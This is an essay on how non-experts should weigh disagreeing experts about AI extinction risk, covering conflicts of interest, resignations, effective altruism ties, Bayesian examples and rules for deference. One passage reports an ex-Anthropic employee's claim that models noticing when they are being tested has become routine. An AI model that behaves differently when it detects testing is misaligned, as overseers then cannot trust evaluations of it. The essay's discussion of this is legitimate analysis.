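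LeCun's interest is fairly clear. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), his company, AMI Labs, is building "world models" for industry. These are AI systems that learn how their surroundings behave. 박 reported that LeCun, at a meeting on industrial AI in Seoul on 12 October, dismissed the idea of an AI takeover and said robots need a completely new kind of AI that can predict what to do next. His company would gain if customers thought today's language models were limited, and it could lose from rules that slowed all AI development.

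His reassurance therefore deserves a modest discount. He was already fairly calm about AI in 2015, long before he founded AMI Labs, so his opinion can't have come from the company. But he was then working at Facebook, which had its own reasons to dislike regulation. His admission in 2023 that nobody had built his solution to the safety problem went against his interest, so it deserves more weight than his confidence.

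LeCun has himself recommended discounting people's claims because of their interests. Fortune (2026) quoted him in May as saying "Don't listen to CEOs", because they have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. He was talking mainly about predictions of mass unemployment, and he told people to listen to economists instead. LeCun is the chairman of AMI Labs, not its chief executive, but he has much the same interest in making its products seem powerful.

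It is harder to say which position the interests of Amodei and Sam Altman favor. Skeptics think they want their products to seem all-powerful, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Huang thinks they want relief from existing laws. Jordan expects them to use safety as an excuse when they miss their financial targets. Andrew Ng said in 2023 that big technology companies wanted rules that would shut out competitors.

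Each of these motives is possible, but critics could find a motive for almost anything an executive said. If Amodei had called AI perfectly safe, they would have accused him of protecting his sales, and with good reason. Someone who would discount his opinion either way should give it no weight, rather than treat his warning as a sign that the danger is fake.

In the Fortune interview, LeCun himself called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right that they are bad for business, the wish to sell AI doesn't explain them well. He attributes them to delusion instead, which is consistent but means giving up the argument from vested interest where extinction is concerned.

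The order of events also helps Amodei, as it does LeCun. Amodei and Christiano published an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, five years before Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic. The paper dealt with accidents rather than extinction, but his concern about safety clearly didn't begin as a way to promote the company.

Huang's reasoning has a different fault. He said the claims made "no sense to me, so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and added that he didn't know what the motives were. Because he inferred ulterior motives from his rejection of the claims, those motives can't be a further reason to reject them. Hong notes that Nvidia supplies much of the industry's computing power and has become the world's most valuable company as demand for AI has grown. A slowdown would probably reduce its sales, so Huang's interest is at least as direct as any he suspects in others.

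Many safety researchers depend on donors who are worried about AI, and some of these researchers would lose their jobs if the public stopped worrying. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026), Faine Greenwood, who writes about drones, compares them to "Drone Safety Researchers" paid vast sums to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into humans. In the comparison, the drone researchers all think the danger is likely before they start.

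Greenwood makes a good point about selection. If donors hire only people who already believe in a danger, agreement among those hired reflects how they were chosen. But this applies in part to the aviation safety experts Greenwood prefers, since few people who think planes never crash spend a career studying crashes. We trust aviation experts anyway because they have records of real accidents, which would expose a badly wrong theory. Greenwood's complaint is strongest when it is about the lack of such records, a problem that would remain even if every safety researcher worked for free.

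Donors worried about AI have funded more than warnings about it. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close links to effective altruism, reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, as Scribner mentions. It also funded the 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%. When researchers funded by such donors find that a danger is small, that finding deserves more weight than the same finding from Nvidia.

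Critics of these researchers have interests too. In the newsletter *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), the writer Émile Torres calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and asks for 97 more paid subscribers to cover the year's bills. Torres's income depends partly on readers who dislike the movement, much as a safety researcher's depends on donors who fear AI. The sums are far smaller, but they can still matter a lot to someone who needs them. However, Torres turned against the movement around 2019, so probably held this opinion before having the subscribers.

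Researchers who study AI's present harms compete for press coverage and grants with those who study extinction risk. This gives them a reason to call extinction risk a distraction, even if they would never say so without believing it. Discounting experts on both sides by the same standard weakens the testimony of both and doesn't obviously favour either.

People can also discount so many experts that nobody is left. Jordan objects to the heads of AI companies as "businessmen selling a technology", and to Hinton because he never created a company that offers real services. Together, these objections exclude both people who run companies and people who don't. LeCun, for example, avoids the second objection only because he is open to the first.

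### Speaking against one's interest

People usually trust a statement more when it goes against the speaker's interests. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months with no stock, because employees must stay for six before it vests. American courts reason similarly. They usually exclude hearsay, but they can admit an unavailable witness's statement if it was so damaging to the witness that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

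An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an expert becomes worried with probability 0.7 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it isn't. Some worried experts keep quiet, and some unworried ones issue warnings because doing so benefits them.

| What kind of expert gives the warning | Chance of warning if worried | Chance of warning if not worried | The warning multiplies the odds of danger by |
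|---|---|---|---|
| One who gains from warning | 60% | 30% | 1.3 |
| One who loses from warning | 10% | 1% | 2.0 |
| One who would never fake a warning | Any | 0% | 2.3 |

The top figure comes from adding up the ways a warning can happen. If the danger is real, the chance of a warning is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.51. If it isn't, the chance is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.39. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.3.

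A warning that goes against the speaker's interests is therefore better evidence than one that serves them, even though fewer people give it. But however much the speaker sacrifices, the ratio can't rise above 2.3, its value for an expert's honest opinion. A sacrifice makes it more likely that the speaker is sincere without making them any better at predicting extinction.

Jordan said that the people who resign "claim to be giving up money" but already have their stock options. Coxon's account contradicts this for Anthropic, but Jordan is partly right, because Coxon told Mills that he still has equity in OpenAI. His warnings could raise the value of that equity by making AI companies look powerful, or lower it by leading to a slowdown. Jordan also suggests that those who resign enjoy the attention and feel virtuous. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

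Coxon was also in a better position to know some of his claims than others. He had firsthand knowledge of what his colleagues believed, and he said that models noticing when people were testing them had become a daily part of the work. He expected Anthropic to compromise on safety because of the pressure to race, but he hadn't seen it do so. His resignation is therefore good evidence that people inside these companies are afraid, but much weaker evidence about what the companies will do.

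Almost all public resignations over extinction risk come from people who think AI is dangerous. An employee who thinks AI is safe has no reason to give up stock to say so. A person who counted resignations as evidence of danger would therefore find more of it as the companies grew, even if the share of worried employees stayed the same.

Hubinger made an admission against his interest without resigning. He leads alignment science at Anthropic, so saying that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence reflects badly on his employer and possibly on him. The admission could also serve his interest, since a safety team with an unsolved problem can ask for a bigger budget. I still find it more persuasive than his figure of more than 10%, because he is one of the people who would know if there were a plan.

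His colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do this when Anthropic went public. Thomas may well have meant it, but it is much easier to say you would give up money than to do it.

Christiano's case is less clear, because he has since joined OpenAI's board. In November he argued that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen, but a pause would slow the company he helps to oversee. However, he had worried about AI for years, so a warning from him is less surprising than one from somebody who had always been calm, though his view that the danger could be very near was newer.

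### Ties to effective altruism

Effective altruists have close ties to the AI industry. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explains that many of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Yann LeCun pointed out that Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei has denied being an effective altruist.

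These ties make people's judgements less independent. If four researchers read the same essays, work in the same offices and take advice from one another, they are likely to make the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 1.6 independent judges under the formula for signatures. A listener who had treated their warnings as four separate pieces of evidence should become less confident.

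The same applies to their opponents. Sacks advises Trump, and Trump called an AI takeover a hoax in a conversation with Huang, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

Experts' shared membership in the effective altruism movement doesn't make their claims about AI risk false, and they may have joined because of what they already believed. Effective altruists offer many of the jobs and grants in AI safety and run many of its conferences, so someone who becomes worried about AI will come across them. Learning that such a person belongs to the movement adds little to knowing that they are worried, and a listener who discounts their opinion for both reasons is counting the same thing twice.

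The ties also explain less than LeCun and the administration suggest. By the account given earlier, Hinton became worried because of his own research on learning in brains and machines, so his opinion would remain even if one ignored every effective altruist. The arguments would remain too, since anyone can examine Hubinger's reasons without considering his associates.

Critics of effective altruism disagree about which way membership biases people. The Trump administration treats effective altruists as enemies of the AI industry. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that they have grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Both charges could be true of different members. If the first applies to a member, their warning about AI is probably exaggerated, but if the second applies, it may be too mild. A listener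 who knows only that someone is an effective altruist can't tell which way to adjust for the bias.

Forlini reports that opponents of regulation use attacks on effective altruism to discredit wider anxiety about AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, for instance, has accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Effective altruists could have terrible politics and still be right about AI. Sam Bankman-Fried, once the movement's best-known donor, went to prison for fraud. His fraud is a good reason to check the accounts of a charity he supported, but it has very little bearing on whether engineers can control superintelligence.

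### Judging experts by their conclusions

When LeCun calls Amodei deluded, he may be judging him mainly by the conclusion Amodei has reached. LeCun also mentioned other signs of trouble, including mental distress among people who fear AI. Forlini adds that staff at several AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off. But distress doesn't show that they are wrong, because people who correctly believed that their work might kill everyone would be distressed too.

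The 2010 experiment by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman tested whether people judge an expert differently when only the expert's conclusion changes. About 1,500 American adults had to imagine that a friend was undecided about climate change, nuclear waste or handguns and planned to read a book by a certain scientist. They saw the scientist's photograph and a CV listing a doctorate and a professorship at leading universities and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They also read an excerpt from the book, in which the scientist called the risk either high or low, with the version chosen at random. They then said whether they considered the scientist a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

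On climate change, the share who said yes was 40 percentage points lower on the left, and 63 points lower on the right, when the scientist disagreed with their side. "Left" and "right" are shorthand here, because the researchers sorted people by their attitudes to equality, authority and individual freedom, not by party.

If people count only those who agree with them as experts, each side can believe that most experts support it, even when they don't. The study also found signs of this. Most of the egalitarian group thought scientists agreed that humans were warming the planet, while few of the opposing group did.

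The experiment measured trust, but not whether reading the excerpt changed participants' opinions about the climate. This matters because trusting someone less when they disagree can be rational. For example, most people would reasonably doubt a stranger's geography degree if the stranger said that Paris is in Germany.

Suppose that you are 90% confident of some claim. You meet an expert who is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or to be guessing, meaning right half the time. The expert says the claim is false. There are four ways this could have happened:

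| The claim is | The expert is | Probability, including the expert's disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| True | Good | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045 |
| True | Guessing | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 |
| False | Good | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045 |
| False | Guessing | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 |

The four probabilities add up to 0.34. The two cases in which the expert is good make up 0.09 of that, so your trust in the expert should fall from 50% to about 26%. The two cases in which the claim is true make up 0.27, so your belief in the claim should fall from 90% to about 79%.

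An expert's dissent is therefore a reason both to trust the expert less and to be less confident in your own belief. Someone who does only the first and remains 90% confident is making an error, because they use the belief to discredit the expert and then use the expert's lack of credibility as a reason to keep the belief.

The error gets worse when several experts dissent. If three such experts independently disagree with you, your belief should fall from 90% to about 41%. Your trust in each of them should be about 45%, up from 26% when only one disagreed, because each expert's dissent makes it more likely that the others are right. Someone who reset their belief to 90% before judging each new expert would trust each one only 26% and never learn anything from them.

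How far trust should fall depends on how confident you were at the start.

| Belief before the expert disagrees | Belief afterwards | Trust in the expert afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 90% | 79% | 26% |
| 99% | 98% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 17% |

How much someone can discount a dissenting expert depends on how sure they already are, from not at all if they have no opinion to completely if they are certain. When Huang said there was a "0% chance" that the world would end by 2030, he left no room for any expert to change his mind, if he meant it literally. Roman Yampolskiy is almost as certain of the opposite, putting his p(doom) at 99.99%, as Axios reports. With the accuracy assumed here, one dissenting expert should lower that only to about 99.98%. By this calculation, both men can dismiss their critics, but only because they began so sure. They need good evidence for that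 initial confidence, and their belief that their critics are unreliable can't be part of it.

LeCun may have made this error about Amodei, but nobody can tell from the interview. He has argued with worried colleagues for years and might have adjusted his opinion before he spoke to Forlini. The same is true of risk proponents who dismiss LeCun. Detecting the error requires knowing what people believed before and after they heard the expert.

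Kahan and colleagues' study wasn't about AI, and no version about AI seems to have been published. In a small experiment, Field gave AI researchers different texts to read and measured how worried they were afterwards, but didn't hold an expert's credentials fixed while changing the expert's opinion.

A version about AI risk would be simple to run. Participants, including some AI researchers, would first give their own probability of an existential catastrophe. They would then read about a fictional computer scientist who has won a major prize. Half would read that the scientist puts the risk at 10%, and half that the scientist considers it negligible. Each half would split into three groups, told either that the scientist works at a university, runs an AI company, or has just resigned from one and given up valuable stock. Everyone would rate the scientist's expertise and then give their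 probability again.

If participants really care about experts' interests, the worried and the calm should discount the same statement from the company head by similar amounts. If they use interests as an excuse, they will mention the company mainly when its head disagrees with them. Participants who call the scientist unreliable for disagreeing, but don't change their own probability at all, have probably made the error in the example.

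## What a consistent standard for deference would look like

Someone who can't follow the technical arguments about AI still has to decide how far to believe Hinton and how far to believe LeCun. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two rival experts. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
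- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though not as proof, because a practised debater can look well informed. Yudkowsky and Soares claim this kind of advantage in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, where they write that scientists who dismiss the danger do so "without articulating much in the way of counterargument". That would count against the skeptics if it were true of the best of them, but LeCun's point about built-in drives is a counterargument. A fair reader would follow that dispute to its end and note which objections each side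 leaves unanswered.

Counting the experts who agree helps only if the additional experts would have caught a mistake. Blind followers of a guru add nothing, and Goldman shows that a person can also add nothing without being a blind follower. Suppose Hinton says the danger is real and Bengio agrees. Bengio's agreement multiplies the odds of danger by

P(Bengio agrees, if Hinton is right) / P(Bengio agrees, if Hinton is wrong)

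If Bengio would agree with Hinton 80% of the time whether Hinton is right or wrong, the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and Bengio's opinion adds no evidence, even though he sometimes dissents. If he would agree 80% of the time when Hinton is right and 50% of the time when Hinton is wrong, the ratio is 1.6 and his agreement adds some evidence. Two colleagues who have discussed a question for years can therefore still provide more evidence together than one would alone, provided each would notice some of the other's errors.

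Credentials are easy to look up, but the Turing Award certifies only skill at building neural networks. Interests are also fairly easy to check, and researchers can sometimes measure their effect. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored studies of better drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap. Even so, measuring the gap gives readers some idea of how much to discount a company-sponsored report. People who accuse AI experts of bias rarely have a comparable measurement.

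Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence novices have about which experts to trust. Only someone with astronomical knowledge can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anybody in Santa Fe will be able to check on that day. Novices can't check extinction forecasts like this. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts, and if it doesn't, survival will be only weak evidence about who forecast better. Someone who gave extinction a 5% chance gave survival 95%, and someone who said 0.1% gave it 99.9%, so survival would favour the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.05. Novices can, however, check forecasts about the pace of AI progress and about how AI models behave in tests, and these forecasts bear on parts of the question.

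Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It argues that philosophers should give up on the problem, because novices' attempts to solve it won't reliably give them better-justified beliefs.

Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can work out what trustworthy climate scientists agree on. They assess each person's expertise, honesty and responsibility towards other researchers, then look for a consensus among the experts who pass. Anderson ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to the leaders of the field in question. Conflicts of interest, selective quotation and misrepresentation of opponents cast doubt on a person's honesty. People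 fail the test of responsibility when they avoid peer review or keep repeating a claim that others have refuted.

The last step fails on AI risk because trustworthy experts disagree. Skeptics also dispute the ranking of expertise, since they doubt that AI safety is a field with leaders worth following. Honesty and responsibility remain useful criteria because anyone can check them on both sides. A risk proponent who has read the corrections but still says that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction fails Anderson's test. So does a skeptic who has learned that respondents to the University College London survey could name only their greatest worry, but keeps citing its 3% as proof that researchers aren't concerned.

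One of Anderson's warning signs is that a person associates with crackpots. This works for climate science, because a layperson can identify the crackpots without first settling the dispute. It is more dangerous to use in the AI debate, because whether Yudkowsky is a crackpot depends largely on whether he is right.

### Judging dissenters without assuming they are wrong

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, the philosopher David Christensen defends a principle he calls Independence, which rules out this mistake. Under this principle, a person deciding how much weight to give someone else's opinion on a claim shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind their own opinion of it.

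David Christensen's standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's equal share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first can't reasonably dismiss her friend's answer just because she got $43 herself. She should treat the two answers as about equally likely.

Independence doesn't always require people to back down. Suppose the first friend has checked her sum repeatedly on paper and with a calculator, and the other says she did the same. Two careful people almost never end up with different answers after that much checking, so somebody is probably joking, lying or confused. The first friend knows she isn't joking and sees no sign that she's confused. She can't be as sure about the other, so she may stay fairly confident in $43. Christensen points out that she could have set out this reasoning before she saw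 the bill.

His observation gives readers a practical test for discounting AI experts, which is whether they could state their rule before hearing any opinion about extinction. "Give less weight to people who profit from being believed" passes this test, but "Give less weight to people who believe in science fiction" doesn't, because nobody can apply it without deciding whether AI takeover is science fiction. Jensen Huang's inference that the warnings must have ulterior motives, because they made no sense to him, fails for the same reason.

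Another of Christensen's examples is about disagreement on many questions at once. A woman knows that her almanac is 98% accurate. Among other almanacs, 99% are equally accurate and 1% are wrong 99% of the time. If a stranger's almanac contradicts hers on one yes-or-no question, her confidence in her answer should fall from 98% to about 60%, assuming the books' errors are independent. If it contradicts hers on 17 questions in a row, the stranger almost certainly has one of the bad almanacs, and her confidence in each of her answers should rise above 99%.

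She can draw that conclusion only because she already had a reason to trust her publisher. Someone who watches Yudkowsky and LeCun disagree about almost everything can infer that at least one of them is a poor judge of the subject, but can't tell which without separate evidence about each man's reliability.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that people should give an equal's conclusions the same weight as their own. Otherwise, someone could decide that they were better than an adviser just by counting their disagreements and assuming the adviser was wrong in most of them. This view seems to imply that people should suspend judgement on nearly everything intelligent people dispute. Elga denies this, and his reason creates a difficulty for anyone who wants neutral ground.

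According to Christensen, Elga considers Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about many related moral, religious and factual questions. To judge neutrally how reliable Beth is on abortion, Ann would have to set aside her opinions on all of these. Elga suggests that there is then no answer to how reliable Ann thinks Beth is. If so, Ann has no reason to regard Beth as an equal and need not move towards her view.

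The questions in the dispute over AI risk are connected in much the same way. LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree about extinction, and also about whether capable machines will seek power, whether today's models are evidence about later ones, and whether arguments made before such machines exist count as knowledge. Either could say that the other's errors on these related questions disqualify him.

Christensen replies that the two sides usually still share some neutral ground. Ann may know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the pressure to compromise should shrink gradually as this shared ground shrinks. A person should move towards a dissenter's view to the extent that neutral evidence gives good reason to think the dissenter is equally well informed and equally likely to have reasoned correctly. A man in a foil hat who rejects nearly everything one believes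 creates little pressure to compromise, because there is almost no neutral evidence that he is well informed or reasons well.

Both sides of the debate accept that Hinton and LeCun are intelligent, understand neural networks and were right about deep learning when most of their colleagues weren't. This gives skeptics neutral grounds for taking Hinton's worry seriously, and risk proponents the same grounds for taking LeCun's calm seriously. These grounds are weaker for estimates of extinction risk than for claims about how networks learn, so each side should adjust its view less on extinction.

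### How much one's own opinion should count

*More hope for conciliationism* (2025) describes the Conciliatory View, on which people should become significantly less confident in a belief when an equal disagrees. Gregory Lewis, who posts on LessWrong as Thrasymachus, defended a very strong version of this view in 2017 under the name of epistemic modesty. He thinks people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of anyone else who is equally good at judging the question. In most cases, this means deferring to an idealised consensus of experts.

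His best argument is about symmetry. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good judges, have the same evidence and have heard each other's reasons. An outsider who knows only this has no reason to favour either, and so would say 60%. Adam also knows that they are equally reliable. His estimate isn't more accurate just because it is his, so he should say 60% as well.

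Averaging two estimates isn't always right, even when they come from equals. Christensen imagines someone who is 92% sure of a claim, having allowed for the chance of a mistake, and whose friend independently reached 91%. Learning of the friend's agreement makes a mistake less likely, so the person should go above 92%. Lewis accepts that simple averaging is only an approximation.

Lewis also asks how people who dismiss experts as biased are any better themselves. Ideology may distort economists' opinions, but it may distort amateurs' opinions just as much, and economists still know more economics. Likewise, people who ignore AI researchers for making poor forecasts need a reason to think their own forecasts are better.

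Yudkowsky attacked modesty the same year in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. His best argument is that modesty makes people throw away evidence about themselves. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers often believe they are awake. Someone who could consider only their belief that they are awake might have to allow a 33% chance that they were dreaming. But people who are awake have much more evidence than that, and they may use it even though a dreamer could claim to have it too. Yudkowsky thinks someone who has studied common reasoning errors and practised avoiding them may likewise take that into account, even if a crackpot would say the same.

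Lewis can reply that people who feel wide awake are nearly always right, whereas people who feel they have seen through the experts are usually wrong. He thinks even unusually good contrarians are wrong more often than not, though they do better than chance. A record of predictions could show that a particular person is an exception, and one reader suggested that Yudkowsky enter a forecasting tournament.

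Yudkowsky also accuses epistemically modest people of making exceptions. He asked one of them why he didn't believe in God when most people do, and the man answered "just no". Lewis has a better answer. He gives God's existence a probability of about 10%, because most believers didn't reach their belief independently and the best-informed people tend to be atheists.

The two are closer in practice than this exchange suggests. Yudkowsky once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to try an improvised one. His lesson failed, and afterwards he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. He therefore defers to people when he has specific evidence of their judgement. In the book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he calls both modesty and immodesty bad heuristics because people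 who use them tend to overcorrect.

For most readers of the AI debate, Lewis's rule is the better starting point, because they have no track record that would justify giving their own hunch extra weight. But they still have to decide whom to defer to, as Lewis recognises. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would probably have denied that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion believe in God, perhaps because believers are more likely to choose that subject. AI safety specialists may be like the physicists, who knew something the larger group didn't, or like the philosophers of religion.

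### A procedure and the reversal check

Whichever experts a person chooses, they can at least avoid choosing them for their conclusions. The following procedure applies Christensen's test to a whole group of experts:

1. Choose the question. State the outcome, the deadline and any assumptions.
2. Choose the group by a feature that doesn't mention their opinions, such as having published at certain conferences in the past two years.
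3. Choose the discounts, including how large they are, and write them down.
4. Look at the opinions, and apply the same discounts to everyone they fit.
5. Run the reversal check, which means asking whether one would still accept the rule if the same experts held the opposite opinions.
6. Report the whole distribution of opinions, along with the number of people who didn't answer.

The question should also specify whether people should give their own impression or their view after considering everyone else's. In another of Lewis's examples, Adam says 80% and Beatrice and Charlie each say 40%, so the average is 53%. If Beatrice hears Adam first and moves to 60%, the average rises to 60%, although nobody has learned anything new about the tree. The average rises because Adam's opinion now counts one and a half times. Surveys that ask only for a probability of doom may contain a lot of this double-counting.

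The order of the steps matters because many rules are defensible. Suppose each of six rules has a one-in-three chance of favouring a given side, independently of the others and of the truth. Someone who tried all six would find at least one favourable rule 91% of the time, and could then defend it sincerely.

Most people who follow the debate know what Hinton and LeCun think, so they can't choose a rule for deferring to experts without knowing which side it favours. But they can borrow a rule they already use for another subject, such as climate change or vaccines. Two people on opposite sides could also agree, before the next survey of AI researchers comes out, on how to weigh its results. Each would have reason to reject rules that favoured the other.

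The reversal check identifies rules that people hold only because they like the results. A skeptic who proposes following superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% in 2022, should ask whether they would keep that rule if the estimate had been 20%. A risk proponent who wants to follow safety specialists should ask whether they would still do so if most specialists came to think the risk was low. Sometimes part of the check can be done with real forecasts. Superforecasters now expect some AI milestones sooner than experts do, so anyone who cited them in 2022 to argue that powerful AI was far off should give their shorter timelines the same weight.

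A person can pass the check and still give the same expert different weight after the reversal. If LeCun announced that AI was likely to kill everyone, his warning would go against his company's interests, so it would deserve more weight than his reassurance does now. This is consistent because the same rule would give more weight to an alarmed expert who began offering reassurance against their own interests.

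A rule for deferring to experts can be consistent and still be useless. Someone could, for example, always defer to the tallest experts, whatever they believed. A good rule also needs independent support, of the kind that Goldman and Anderson look for.

The last step stops people from hiding a disagreement by reporting only a single number. A reader who hears only the AI experts' median of 3% from the 2022 tournament would wrongly think the experts roughly agreed.

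### Six rules applied to the same evidence

The table applies six rules that people use, or could use, to the evidence on AI risk. The percentages don't all refer to the same outcome or period, so small differences between them mean little.

| Rule | Approximate verdict | Main weakness | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow prize winners | Two of the three 2018 laureates are worried, with estimates from below 1% (LeCun) to 10–20% (Hinton) | There are very few of them, and they won for other work | Skeptics, or risk proponents if Richard Sutton counts as calm |
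| Follow the median published researcher | 5% for extinction or a similar loss of power | About 85% didn't answer, and few had studied the question | Skeptics, and risk proponents who think it far too low |
| Follow safety specialists | Probably 10% or more | Worried people are more likely to enter the field | Skeptics |
| Follow superforecasters | 0.38% for extinction by 2100 | They underestimated AI progress, and nobody can test their long-range skill | Risk proponents |
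| Follow only people without a stake | No figure | Almost nobody qualifies | Both sides |
| Follow nobody | No figure | Readers must rely on their own judgement | Anyone on either side who cites experts |

The verdict for safety specialists is the least certain. It relies on individuals such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the risk at more than 10% within a decade, and on a small study in which experts gave 20% by 2100. The study's organisers recruited those experts because they were concerned about AI risk, so a full poll of specialists might produce a lower figure. The figures for researchers (2023) and superforecasters (2022) are more reliable but predate most of the recent progress.

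*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* recommends giving any single laureate less weight than a leading expert would get on most other questions. Adding this to the prize-winner rule reduces the damage if one laureate is badly wrong, but readers still won't know what position to take between Hinton's and LeCun's.

A rule of following only people without a stake depends on how it defines a stake, though it sounds the fairest of the six. If only present income from AI counts, Hinton may qualify, since he left Google, and the rule comes close to deferring to him alone. If reputation also counts, the rule excludes him and any academic who has taken a public position, because they would lose face if their views looked foolish. Most of the people left have never thought about the subject. A better rule would include people with a stake but discount what they say by a stated amount.

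Mizrahi makes the best case for following nobody. Besides doubting experts' accuracy, he argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that they are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. But if experts are no better than novices, a reader gains nothing by ceasing to defer to them. Lewis's question about how one is better applies here too. The public's poor forecasts on the 2022 tournament's questions also count against the strongest form of Mizrahi's claim.

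No rule that gives a number supports a probability of zero, so nobody can conclude that there is no risk by deferring to any of these groups. None supports Yudkowsky's figure of over 95% either. Even Hinton's independent impression of more than 50% is well below that, so anyone who shares Yudkowsky's figure needs to rely on arguments instead of experts. People who follow nobody can't appeal to experts for either extreme.

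Whether the risk is closer to 0.4% or to 10% depends heavily on the rule for choosing which experts to defer to. Applying the rules carefully won't close that gap. Narrowing it would require evidence about which group judges this sort of question best. Until then, anyone who quotes one group's figure should also say what the other groups think.

### From divided experts to a decision

The share of experts who hold a view differs from the probability that the view is true, but people sometimes confuse the two and conclude from an even split that the probability must be about 50%. Experts might divide evenly over whether the risk of extinction exceeds 1%, for example, even though none of them puts it near 50%.

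Even if the experts are answering yes or no to the claim itself, an even split between equally reliable and independent experts should not change anyone's estimate. In the earlier example of 20 experts, ten in favour and ten against would give a likelihood ratio of 1, so someone who began at 1% or 10% would stay there. A split would justify 50% only for someone who had started at 50%, and few people start by giving even odds to something that has never happened.

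When experts give probabilities, the answer also depends on how one combines them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's small study, the concerned group gave an existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance and the skeptical group gave it 0.12%. The ordinary average is about 10%. Another common method converts the probabilities to odds, multiplies them and takes the square root:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017

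That converts back to a probability of about 1.7%. The ordinary average makes sense for someone who thinks one group is exactly right but has no idea which. The other method is more natural for someone who thinks both groups are somewhat misreading the same evidence, in opposite directions. The choice of method changes the result about sixfold, so people should make it before they see the results.

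Even when the probability of extinction is low, whether to take a precaution depends on how much it would reduce the risk and what its downsides are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a requirement to test new models is justified if the chance of extinction is above 0.1%, and a long halt to AI development only if it is above 3%. Someone who defers to superforecasters should then support the tests and oppose the halt, while someone who defers to the median researcher should support both. They can agree on the tests without agreeing on which experts to trust.

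Whether a halt is justified also depends on how well it would work. Suppose the 3% threshold assumed that a halt would halve the risk. If some countries ignored the halt, so that it cut the risk by only a tenth, the risk would have to be five times as high to justify the same cost, and the threshold would rise to 15%. A person who accepted a 10% estimate could then reasonably oppose the halt. To decide, they would need to know how governments would behave and how much the benefits of AI are worth, and Hinton's and LeCun's expertise in neural networks gives them no special authority on either.
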